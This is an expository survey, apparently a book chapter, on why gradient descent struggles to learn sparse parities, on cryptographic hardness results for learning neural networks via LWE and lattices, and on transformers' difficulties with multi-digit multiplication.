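If $k$ is odd, the relevant coefficients have even degree, and all even-degree coefficients of a majority vote are zero. Some of the networks then fail to learn the parity unless their units have biases, which break the symmetry between $+1$ and $-1$.

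Barak and colleagues turn this into a proof for even $k$. They show that SGD with batches of about $n^k$ examples learns any parity of $k$ bits when the network has one hidden layer of $2^k$ ReLU units, up to a factor that depends on $k$ and the target error, and is suitably initialized with weights of $\pm1$. With batches this large, a single step identifies the relevant bits, and the remaining steps only fit the output weights. The proof doesn't cover Gaussian or uniform starting weights, or the small batches that also worked in the experiments. To test whether the mechanism extends to these starting weights, they computed exact gradients for 15 bits over all 32,768 inputs. A fair share of random starting weights had gaps about as large as that of a majority vote.

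With small batches, the gap moves the relevant weights slightly in a consistent direction at each step, and this drift eventually outgrows the random movement from sampling noise. A learner could measure the initial gradient precisely by holding the weights still until it had seen enough data. SGD moves them throughout, so it averages gradients taken at many different weight settings, and Barak and colleagues suspect that this is why the exponent worsens on longer inputs. The movement can also help, as in a single sine unit, where the gap grew during training.

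Extra layers can provide a useful gradient when the first layer alone would get none. In a three-layer network whose units square their summed inputs, the first layer produces only polynomials of degree 2, which have no correlation with a parity of four bits, so training that layer by itself would give a gradient of exactly zero. But the next layer squares again, so the whole network can represent the parity of four bits as a parity of two smaller parities, and the gradient that passes back through the second layer is informative. All ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps, for up to four bits among 30, with two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

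### Evidence against blind search

Random guessing among the sets would also take about $n^k$ tries, so the number of steps alone can't show that training uses the gap. Training could instead be searching at random until it finds the answer, though several of the experiments are evidence against this.

Barak and colleagues recorded how long each of a million training runs took. Some were very slow, but none succeeded near the start. If each step were a fresh random guess among 19,600 sets of bits, about 50 of the runs would have succeeded on the first guess, and success at any later step would have been less likely than at the first.

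Training time also depends much more on the starting weights than on which random batches are drawn. When the researchers reran training from the same starting weights with different batches, the loss curves were very similar, but changing the starting weights changed the curves a lot. If training found the parity through random guesses driven by batch noise, changing the batches should have mattered most.

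Width provides another test, because if each unit were an independent random search, a thousand units would finish about a thousand times sooner than one. The researchers trained networks with up to three million hidden units on parities of three bits among 30, 40 and 50. The number of steps needed stopped falling well before that width. The main benefit of a wide layer was fewer very slow runs.

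The networks still learned a parity of three bits among 50 when 49% of the labels were wrong, although this took many more steps. This suggests that they had not learned to do Gaussian elimination, which would fail at that level of noise. A method based on averaging can still work because the noise only shrinks the average.

### A long plateau and a sudden drop

In most of these runs, the error stays at chance level for a long time and then quickly falls to zero. A simplified PolyNet shows why. Its input has $k$ equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit, and its output is the product of $k$ weighted sums, one per block. With the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For each relevant weight, it is, up to sign, the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights.

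Suppose that $k=4$ and all the weights start at 1. The four relevant weights then stay equal, and their common value $v$ follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}}.$$

The larger $v$ is, the faster it grows, and it goes to infinity at $t=0.5$. With blocks of 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant bits in each block add up to a random number with a typical size of about 10, which outweighs the relevant bit while $v$ is small. The output has the right sign only if an even number of the four sums have the wrong sign, so a slight advantage in each block almost vanishes in the product. Accuracy doesn't pass 51% until $v$ reaches 5 at $t=0.48$, after 96% of the time has passed. Barak and colleagues prove that for any $k\ge3$ this share approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

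The weights grow throughout the plateau, but the error barely changes. One of the simplest measures of progress the researchers found is the largest distance that any first-layer weight has moved from its starting value. During the plateau, this distance grows visibly faster than when the same network trains on random labels. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant. Plots of individual weights show the relevant ones separating from the rest, and the loss drops only once they are larger than all the irrelevant ones.

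In networks with 1,000 hidden units that each compute $z^k$, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. It fell faster with wider layers and larger batches. Nobody has explained why ReLU networks of the same width still plateau.

A fixed training set can also produce grokking, the delay seen earlier with ten-bit parities. Barak and colleagues observed it in a network with 100 hidden units trained repeatedly on far fewer than $n^k$ examples. They used a suitable amount of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Too much weight decay stopped the network from learning anything.

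### Trading width, data and steps

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, split the $n^k$ cost into four resources. Let $r$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of steps, $\tau$ the error in each entry of the gradient and $\delta$ the probability of success. If

$$\frac{r\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta}\le\frac12\binom nk,$$

then for at least one hidden set, the first $T$ steps are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, independent of the target. Since a precision of $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, a learner can pay with a larger network, more steps, more data, or a lower chance of success. As in other statistical query bounds, an adversary chooses the errors.

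Suppose a network with 10,000 weights trains for 100,000 steps on 100-bit inputs, with a target success rate of one half. For ten hidden bits, the bound requires each step's gradient to be as precise as an average over roughly 4,000 examples, which is easy. For 20 hidden bits, the gradient must be as precise as an average over about 130 billion examples.

Edelman and colleagues also found that a wider network can learn from fewer examples when each hidden unit starts with $s$ randomly chosen weights set to 1 and the others at 0. With 100 bits, four of them relevant, and $s=20$, about one unit in 800 starts out connected to all four relevant bits. For such a unit the problem has only 20 bits, so it needs on the order of $20^3=8{,}000$ examples to find the gap rather than $100^3$, or a million. A wider network has more of these units, so in this setting width does provide a kind of parallel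 search.

They tested this in about 200,000 training runs, with hidden layers of 10 to 100,000 units and fixed training sets of 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned from sets far smaller than $n^k$, and widening the layer never hurt. This held for both ordinary and sparse starting weights, though sparse ones needed less data. The main saving from width was in data, which is compatible with the earlier finding that width gives no proportional speedup, because those runs had an unlimited supply of new examples and measured only the number of steps.

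A change to the update rule reduces the data requirement without a wide network. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, move each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and don't move it if the gradient is below a threshold. Their hidden units compute $z^k$. The derivative of $z^k$ has degree $k-1$, so it has no Fourier coefficients of degree $k+1$, and the population gradient on irrelevant bits is exactly zero. Once a batch is large enough to bring the noise below the threshold, the gradient moves only the relevant weights, and weight decay shrinks the others. Training takes on the order of $\log n$ steps and about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Each example counts as one query per input bit for each hidden unit, so for a fixed $k$ the total is about $n^k$ queries, which matches the lower bound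 up to logarithmic factors. But the power in the hidden units has to equal the number of relevant bits, which a learner might not know.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the width a network needs to find a parity during training with the width it needs to represent the solution. The paper measures *effective width*, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate everything the hidden units compute, so duplicate units add nothing. Representing a known parity of $k$ bits requires an effective width proportional to $k$, regardless of the input length $n$. To discover the parity through training, the effective width times the number of examples has to reach about $n^{k-1}$. One of the paper's constructions gives each unit a random pool of $s$ input bits and needs about $(n/s)^{k-1}$ units.

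The table compares these results for a fixed $k$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Hidden units | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SGD from a $\pm1$ start (Barak and colleagues) | constant | $n^{k+1}$ |
| Gradient descent, sparse start (Edelman and colleagues) | $(n/s)^k$ | $n^2s^{k-1}$ |
| Sign-based SGD (Kou and colleagues) | constant | $n^{k-1}$ |
| Pools of $s$ inputs (Singh and colleagues) | $(n/s)^{k-1}$ | $s^{k-1}$ |

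The last row is the least certain description of real training. It depends on treating the allowed error in the gradient as ordinary sampling error, and the general trade-off also assumes that the first-layer weights aren't negative. In experiments with three hidden bits, the effective width summed over all steps grew roughly as $n^2$, as predicted, but the inputs had only 5 to 11 bits and the measurements give only an upper bound on effective width.

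More data can slow training down. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained networks on the parity of six bits hidden among 20, using the whole training set at every step. With 16,384 examples, training took 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it took more than 2,000 steps, each requiring 64 times as much computation, so training on the smaller set used about 99% less computation overall. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the output weight of its unit, so the first layer learns faster once the output weights have grown. Accidental correlations in a small sample make the output weights grow early. In support of this explanation, Liu and colleagues found that starting with a small set of *randomly* labelled examples gave a similar speedup. Choosing better initial weight sizes or step sizes for each layer removed much of the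 difference between small and large sets.

### What the exponent means in practice

For any fixed $k$, the computation required grows as a power of the input length $n$, which theorists count as efficient. But doubling $n$ multiplies the computation by 8 when $k=3$ and by about 1,000 when $k=10$. The table shows how many sets of $k$ bits can be chosen from 100, and how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion per second.

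| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | about 5 hours |
| 20 | $5.4\times10^{20}$ | about 17,000 years |
| 50 | $1.0\times10^{29}$ | about 3 trillion years |

The improvements above either lower the exponent by one or two or use a wider network to reduce the data needed, but the exponent still contains $k$. Training can therefore find a parity of three or four bits among 100, and perhaps ten with a great deal of computation, but finding one of 20 or more is infeasible.

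The limit is much lower with an ordinary training budget. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) trained networks on parities of half the input bits, for 10,000 steps with batches of 256. A three-layer network reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and ten times as much data raised this only to 22 bits. A transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it failed above 10 bits when every batch contained new examples.

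These failures were partly due to too little training. On 18-bit inputs, the transformer trained on 80,000 examples got only 51% of them right after 10,000 steps, but it had learned the parity perfectly after 100,000. There are only 48,620 ways to choose 9 of 18 bits, so ten times as many steps can be enough. No realistic increase would be enough for 50 of 100 bits, because there are far more possible sets.

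The exceptions are parities over nearly all the bits, which networks can learn from a $\pm1$ initialization. But Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that if the numbers of bits inside and outside the parity both keep growing, SGD with large batches and limited precision fails on fully connected networks from any initialization.

Gaussian elimination avoids the $n^k$ cost, but only if every label is correct. Theorists believe that if even a few labels are noisy, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as $n^{ck}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Gradient descent is therefore slow on noisy sparse parities mainly because the problem appears to be hard for any algorithm.

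## Which functions can no efficient algorithm learn?

Noisy sparse parity appears to be hard for every algorithm to learn, and cryptography provides many more functions like it. An encryption scheme is secure only if its output looks random to anyone without the key. Computing that output with the key takes little work, so a network of modest size can represent the function. But any efficient way of learning it from examples, by gradient descent or otherwise, would be an attack on the encryption.

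### Why no efficient search always finds the best network

Networks of polynomial size can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Abbe and colleagues (2021) point out that training could therefore learn all of these functions if gradient descent always found the global minimum of the loss.

A global search wouldn't need an unusual amount of data. Suppose that a network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each computes the target. There are at most $2^{160{,}000}$ networks of this size, and each one that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs matches $m$ random examples with probability below $0.99^m$. For 12 million examples, the product of these two numbers is practically zero. Any network of this size that fits all the examples is therefore almost certainly right on at least 99% of new inputs.

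A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions $F_K$, one for each secret key $K$. Anyone who knows $K$ can compute $F_K(x)$ quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from coin flips. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the output is one bit. For each key, a fairly small network with the key built into its weights computes $F_K$.

Now suppose an efficient learner could study examples of $F_K$ and then predict 51% of new outputs correctly. An attacker could give it examples of an unknown function and score its predictions on 100,000 new inputs. If the labels are coin flips, the score will almost always be within half a percentage point of 50%. From a score of about 51%, the attacker could tell that the labels came from $F_K$, which a pseudorandom function must prevent. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all networks of this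 size, and no efficient global search over them exists.

Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Abbe and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions a mild assumption, because it amounts to assuming that cryptography is possible at all.

As with parity, the examples contain enough information to identify the target. A wrong key should match 140 random labels with probability about $2^{-140}$, and there are only $2^{128}$ keys, so 140 examples almost certainly determine the right one. But for a good cipher, nobody knows a shortcut comparable to Gaussian elimination. Checking all the keys one by one, at a billion per second, would take about $10^{22}$ years.

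Letting the learner choose its own inputs doesn't help in general. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove that if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks with some fixed number of layers, even when it can query the network's output at any input. They note that such queries do make efficient learning possible for networks with a single hidden layer.

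These results rule out the kind of search that some arguments about AI risk assume, one that finds the best network for every target. A search could still find the best network for many targets of practical interest.

### Fitting a network with two hidden units

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that finding weights that exactly fit a given set of examples is NP-hard, even for a network with only two hidden units. According to Abbe and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard even when such a network produced the labels, so that a perfect fit exists. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, including many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

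The theorem leaves a learner two ways out, however. It concerns the worst possible sets of examples, which needn't resemble data from any natural source. It also requires a network of the same small size, although a learner only has to predict well. Suppose that each label is the product of two threshold units' outputs, with values $\pm1$. The label is then the sign of

$$(u\cdot x-\theta)(v\cdot x-\phi),$$

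which is a polynomial of degree 2. A single threshold unit can fit the examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs (5,050 products for 100 inputs, counting squares), and linear programming finds its weights efficiently.

Hardness results from cryptography close both gaps. Their target functions are defined by randomly drawn keys, and the results apply to learners regardless of how they make predictions.

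### Decryption as a learning problem

Kearns and Valiant (1994) obtained such results from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore produce unlimited training data by encrypting random bits and recording each ciphertext with its bit. If an efficient algorithm could learn the decryption function from these examples, the attacker could read other people's messages. So no efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions that includes the decryption functions of a secure scheme.

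Kearns and Valiant relied on the difficulty of problems such as factoring large numbers, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Klivans and Sherstov (2009) instead used a problem about lattices for which no efficient quantum algorithm is known. Assuming this problem is hard, they showed that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn. These functions output 1 only if all of several threshold units are on, so a network with one hidden layer can compute them. The inputs are strings of bits drawn from a non-uniform distribution.

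### Learning with errors

Klivans and Sherstov's proof goes through *learning with errors* (LWE), a noisy relative of the hidden parity. The secret is a list $s$ of $n$ whole numbers between 0 and $q-1$. Each example consists of a random list $a$ of the same kind and the number

$$b=a\cdot s+e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ is a small random error. The task is to recover $s$. With $q=17$, $s=(3,5)$ and $a=(4,9)$, the product $a\cdot s$ is 57, which leaves a remainder of 6. An error of 1 turns this into $b=7$. If $q=2$ and $e$ is occasionally 1, the problem is exactly parity with noisy labels.

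Gaussian elimination would find $s$ if the equations had no errors, but the errors make it fail for much the same reason as on noisy parity. To cancel an unknown, elimination multiplies equations by numbers of size up to $q/2$, which multiplies their errors by the same numbers. After a few cancellations, the error can be anything from 0 to $q-1$.

LWE yields a simple encryption scheme. The public key is a list of examples $(a,b)$. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of them to get a pair $(a',b')$ and, if the bit is 1, adds $q/2$ (rounded) to $b'$. The owner of $s$ computes $b' - a'\cdot s$ and checks whether the result is close to 0 or to $q/2$. Decryption is therefore a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs, as parity is, and a zigzag function built from ReLU units can compute it.

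The evidence that LWE is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, like the corners of a slanted grid in $d$ dimensions. Finding its shortest nonzero vector, even approximately, seems to be very hard when $d$ is large. An efficient algorithm for random LWE problems would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in *every* lattice, to within a factor that is polynomial in $d$. So LWE is hard if even a few lattices are hard. The LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász (1982) is still essentially the best polynomial-time method known for approximating the shortest vector, and it guarantees only an exponential factor. But nobody has shown that approximation to within a polynomial factor is NP-hard, so confidence that it is hard rests largely on decades of failed attempts to find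 an efficient algorithm.

### From lattices to one hidden layer

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, give a reduction that is short enough to sketch. It starts from a continuous version of LWE, in which $x$ has $d$ standard Gaussian coordinates, $w$ is a hidden direction of length 1, and

$$z=\gamma\,(w\cdot x)+\xi \pmod 1$$

with a small Gaussian error $\xi$. The task is to tell such pairs $(x,z)$ from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random and has nothing to do with $x$. Bruna and colleagues had shown that when $\gamma\ge2\sqrt d$, an efficient method for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating shortest vectors.

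Suppose that someone has an efficient learner for periodic functions of a hidden direction. To decide where a set of pairs came from:

1. Replace each $z$ by $\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ has period 1 and a limited slope, such as a cosine.
2. Train the learner on some of the pairs $(x,\phi(z))$.
3. Test it on the others, and check whether it predicts better than a constant.

If the pairs come from continuous LWE, the "mod 1" has no effect because $\phi$ is periodic. The label is then $\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ plus an error of at most the maximum slope of $\phi$ times $|\xi|$. These are slightly noisy examples of a function the learner can learn, so it predicts the labels better than a constant does. If $z$ is random instead, no learner can do better than a constant. Even a learner with a very small advantage would therefore solve the lattice problem. The required frequency, around $\sqrt d$, is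 also the scale at which the gradients in Shamir's analysis become exponentially small.

The error in these labels depends on the input, so Song and colleagues state their theorem for noise that an adversary may choose. The hardness could therefore come from the adversary rather than the function. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) rules this out by adding enough Gaussian noise to the labels to mask the irregular part of the error, so that the total is almost indistinguishable from ordinary Gaussian noise. It also replaces the periodic function with the matching ReLU zigzag described earlier. The result covers networks with one hidden layer of slightly more than $\sqrt{d\log d}$ units, standard Gaussian inputs and noise as small as one over any polynomial in $d$. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably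 better than a constant on this class.

### A lattice algorithm that succeeds where gradients fail

When the noise is small enough, an algorithm that doesn't use gradients can efficiently learn the same periodic functions. Song and colleagues show that for the target $\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x)$, $d+1$ examples are enough to find $w$, up to its sign, in polynomial time.

Take one input and the target $\cos(2\pi vx)$ with $v=3.7$. At $x=0.83$ the product $vx$ is 3.071, and at $x=1.31$ it is 4.847. The inverse cosine of each label gives the distance from $vx$ to the nearest whole number, 0.071 in the first case and 0.153 in the second. The learner doesn't know which whole numbers these are, or whether $vx$ lies above or below them. But both examples must give the same $v$, and

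$$\frac{3+0.071}{0.83}=\frac{5-0.153}{1.31}=3.7 .$$

In $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ inputs satisfy an equation $\sum_i\lambda_i x_i=0$, whose coefficients the learner can calculate. If $r_i$ is the distance for the $i$-th example, $K_i$ the unknown whole number and $\epsilon_i=\pm1$ the unknown side, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}\lambda_i\,(K_i+\epsilon_i r_i)=0 .$$

The unknowns in this equation are all integers, and the LLL algorithm can recover them because it is good at finding integer relations between known real numbers. The values of $\gamma\,w\cdot x_i$ are then known, and linear algebra gives $w$.

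However, like elimination on parity, this method needs nearly exact equations. LLL may return a relation exponentially larger than the shortest one, so the labels need enough digits to ensure that no wrong relation of that size holds by accident. The theorem allows an error of roughly $e^{-d^3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten inputs that is around $10^{-434}$, whereas double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits.

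At higher noise levels, the examples still determine the direction. Song and colleagues give an algorithm that tolerates a small constant amount of noise and needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, but it tries exponentially many directions. Between these two regimes, when the noise is one over a polynomial in $d$, the lattice assumption rules out every efficient algorithm. For networks with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues extend the hard range to much lower noise levels. They show that an efficient learner that worked at any noise level above roughly $e^{-\sqrt d}$ would be a major advance in lattice algorithms.

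### Hardness without noise

Two hidden layers are enough to make a network hard to learn, even from exact labels. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove this using *learning with rounding*, a variant of LWE that rounds $a\cdot s$ to a coarser scale instead of adding a random error. Rounding hides the low-order digits much as noise does, but each label is still fully determined by its input.

That function takes discrete inputs, and the researchers wanted hardness for Gaussian ones. They improved a conversion that Daniely and Vardi had invented. For inputs of $\pm1$, an attacker multiplies each bit by the size of a random Gaussian number, which produces an exactly Gaussian input $z$ whose signs are the original bits. A network can recover the signs with a steep ramp, except when a coordinate of $z$ is very close to zero. To deal with these cases, the conversion uses the target

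$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\mathrm{sign}(z))-\mathrm{bad}(z)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{bad}(z)$ is large whenever the ramp is unreliable, so that the output there is zero. Because $\mathrm{bad}$ doesn't involve the secret, the attacker can compute the correct label for $z$ from the original label. A learner for the Gaussian problem would thus also solve the discrete one. Daniely and Vardi's version needed three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues' version needs two.

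Their theorem rules out a squared error of one over some polynomial in $d$, which is weaker than ruling out any improvement on a constant. But they also prove a bound against all statistical queries for the same kind of network, with no cryptographic assumption.

| Result | Network | Inputs | Label noise | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | one hidden layer, threshold units | non-uniform bits | none | approximating shortest vectors |
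| Daniely and Vardi | three hidden layers | Gaussian | none | predicting certain pseudorandom generators |
| Song and colleagues | one periodic unit | Gaussian | small, adversarial | approximating shortest vectors |
| Chen and colleagues | two hidden layers | Gaussian | none | learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues | one hidden layer | Gaussian | small, Gaussian | approximating shortest vectors |

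Whether an efficient algorithm can learn every network with one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs and exact labels is still open.

Like the counting argument for parities, these theorems are about families of functions and don't show that any particular network is hard to learn. Many networks are easy to learn. Li and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for a single neuron, and others for networks with one hidden layer whose weight vectors are linearly independent. For ReLU networks of any depth without biases, Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs but can grow very fast with the size of the network. The hard families contain secrets that someone could use as encryption keys, and there is no general reason to expect a function engineers want to learn, such as one that recognises faces, to have that structure.

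### Have the assumptions weakened?

Two results that AI systems produced in late 2026 bear on these assumptions. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability (deciding whether a logical formula can be true) takes exponential time. As Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, this doesn't establish that P equals NP, so Blum and Rivest's theorem has the same implications as before. The speedup is also purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses.

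The refutation does lead to slightly faster attacks on LWE. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive one for secrets made of zeros and ones, with extensions to other versions of the problem. It takes $2^{N/\sqrt{\log N}}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent, where $N$ measures the size of the problem. That is below exponential but far above polynomial. The hardness theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists or, for learning with rounding, that no slightly slower algorithm exists either.

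The second result is about quantum computers, which matter here because the reductions from lattices are quantum. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for certain *structured* lattices. In these lattices, a fixed algebraic rule relates the coordinates, which makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, gives a running time of $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured components is fixed and their size $n$ grows. Using this algorithm to break even the smallest versions of the current encryption standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The standards use components of size 256 to 1,024, and the attack gains an advantage only at extremely large sizes, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering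 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE is no longer considered hard for quantum computers, but that generic LWE apparently still is. The learning results above use generic LWE. They need only some lattices to be hard, so they would hold even if every structured lattice turned out to be easy. The other papers that Anthropic released that day strengthen the basis for these results. 每日天使 (2026) reports in *人类最强加密防线被破解？* that one of them gives a quantum reduction from finding approximately shortest vectors to LWE and to the problem of estimating their length.

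Claims of a polynomial-time quantum attack on the generic problem have failed so far. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) reports that one such claim was withdrawn within days because of a bug its author couldn't fix. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted an algorithm for a related problem. fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* links to a refutation written in the proof-checking language Lean. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions, but the flaws were in the constructions themselves, not in the hardness assumptions they rely on.

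One can also attack LWE by training a network on examples of it, and *TAPAS* (2025) provides datasets for this. Such a network faces the same problem as with parities. If $q$ is prime and neither of two secrets is a multiple of the other, their values of $a\cdot s$ for a random $a$ are independent. The two targets are therefore uncorrelated, and the gradient depends very little on which one is correct. Training should have the best chance when the secret is all zeros except for a few ones, because there are then only as many candidates as for a sparse parity. CIRG considers the best earlier attacks on the current standards far from practical. The theoretical advances of 2026 came from models that proved theorems, not from networks trained on LWE examples.

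## Does training fail on practical structured tasks?

Gradient descent has failed on simple versions of multiplying numbers, reading images and finding routes, which are closer to ordinary uses of neural networks than learning hidden parities or encryption keys. Counting arguments can't explain most of these failures, because those arguments apply to large families of possible targets, whereas multiplication, for example, is a single function. The cause must lie in the network, the data format or the training signal, and a small change to one of these often makes the task learnable.

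### Line images, trained end to end and in parts

In the line-image task described earlier, the label is the parity of the slopes in $k$ images, and training on that label alone (end-to-end training) failed when $k$ was three or more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried adding a second loss that scored the image-reading network on the slope of each image. With the added loss, training quickly reached a good solution for every $k$ they tried. They ran it for 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for end-to-end training.

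The two versions use the same networks, so they can represent the same functions, but the feedback differs. The label is $y_1y_2\cdots y_k$, where $y_j=\pm1$ is the slope in image $j$. To learn to read the first image, the network needs feedback on $y_1$, but the label contains $y_1$ only multiplied by all the other slopes. An untrained network's scores are almost unrelated to the slopes, so it can't cancel the other factors, and each additional image weakens the feedback further.

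Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified version, in which each image is a list of $d$ Gaussian numbers and its slope is the sign of $u\cdot x$ for a hidden direction $u$. The variance of the gradient across possible directions is then at most

$$G(w)^2\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{d}}\right)^{k},$$

where $G$ is the network's sensitivity, as before, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With $d=784$ (the number of pixels) and $c=1$, the factor after $G^2$ is about 0.017 for two images, 0.004 for three and 0.001 for four. The theorem therefore explains why the task gets harder with each image, but not why training breaks down at exactly three. The evidence for that is the signal-to-noise ratio measured in the actual experiment.

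### Multiplication

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which in arithmetic tasks are mostly single digits. Each layer contains attention heads, which compute weighted averages of the information at other positions. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. They used 80,800 training examples and required the model to output the digits of the product directly, starting with the units.

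The model got about 1% of products right, even on the training examples, although around 81% of the individual digits were correct. Longer training, up to 60 epochs, made no difference. A transformer with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The directly trained model fails mainly on the middle digits of the product. In long multiplication, each column's total is the sum of its digit-pair products and the carry from the previous column. The last digit of that total goes in the answer, and the rest is carried. The table shows each step for $8331\times5015=41{,}779{,}965$ and which digits the model learned.

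| Column | Sum of digit products | With carry | Digit | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (units) | 5 | 5 | 5 | learned early |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 6 | learned early |
| 3 | 18 | 19 | 9 | learned later |
| 4 | 48 | 49 | 9 | not learned |
| 5 | 23 | 27 | 7 | not learned |
| 6 | 15 | 17 | 7 | not learned |
| 7 | 40 | 41 | 1 | not learned |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | learned early |

The units digit of the product depends on only one pair of input digits, and one can usually guess the product's first digit from the first digits of the two factors. The fourth digit from the right depends on four pairs and on a carry determined by six other pairs. When Bai and colleagues changed single digits in the input, the middle digits of the directly trained model's output did not change as they should have.

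The same two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers changed the training data. At first, each example contained the worked steps between the question and the answer. After every epoch, they removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and answer were left. The finished model answers without writing out any steps, so this small network can represent a solution that direct training fails to find.

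A second fix, which needed no worked steps, raised accuracy to 99%. Bai and colleagues added a loss that trained some attention heads to predict the column total including the carry (the third column of the table). The model learned the digits from the outermost inwards.

Bai and colleagues conclude that direct training gets stuck in a local optimum that lacks the necessary connections between distant digits. The two fixes support the claim that these connections are missing. It is less certain that the model is stuck in a local optimum, because a very flat region would produce the same loss curves. Model size may also matter more than their 12-layer test suggests, since they cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95%, far above 1%.

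Changing the spacing between digits can also greatly improve accuracy. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million weights on a million four-digit products, again without written steps. With the digits next to each other, it got 1% right. With a space between every two digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The version without spaces was run only once, but its middle digits never converged in 200,000 steps.

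Spaces roughly double the distance between digits that have to interact, so distance alone can't explain why training fails. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space before each digit gives the model a position with no other use, where it can compute the carry. Experiments on the trained models fit this. For one middle column, copying the internal state at that position from an example with a different carry changed the output digit to match in up to 84% of cases. But the extra positions also give the model more room for computation in general, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

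Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that multiplication doesn't inherently require distant digits to interact. Wei represents two binary numbers as a grid in which cell $(i,j)$ holds the product of bit $i$ of one number and bit $j$ of the other. At every step, each value outside the first column moves one cell diagonally towards it. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. For $n$-bit numbers, the first column contains the product after about $n+2$ steps.

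A network with 321 weights learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits.

Wei's result shows that the difficulty of learning multiplication depends on how the task is presented, but not that gradient descent can discover multiplication from questions and answers. The grid already contains every partial product, and the training examples are pairs of consecutive grids from a run of the correct algorithm. The network therefore had to learn only a single local step, with the right answer supplied for each cell. Wei also trained five other networks on the same grids, including transformers, and all five learned the step perfectly. They failed later, when they had to apply it repeatedly to larger grids, which is a failure to generalise to new sizes rather than a failure of training.

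Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success either if one step is too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small models that wrote out partial products and still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For $983\times43$, one model got all six partial products right, but the format required it to add them all at once, and it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269.

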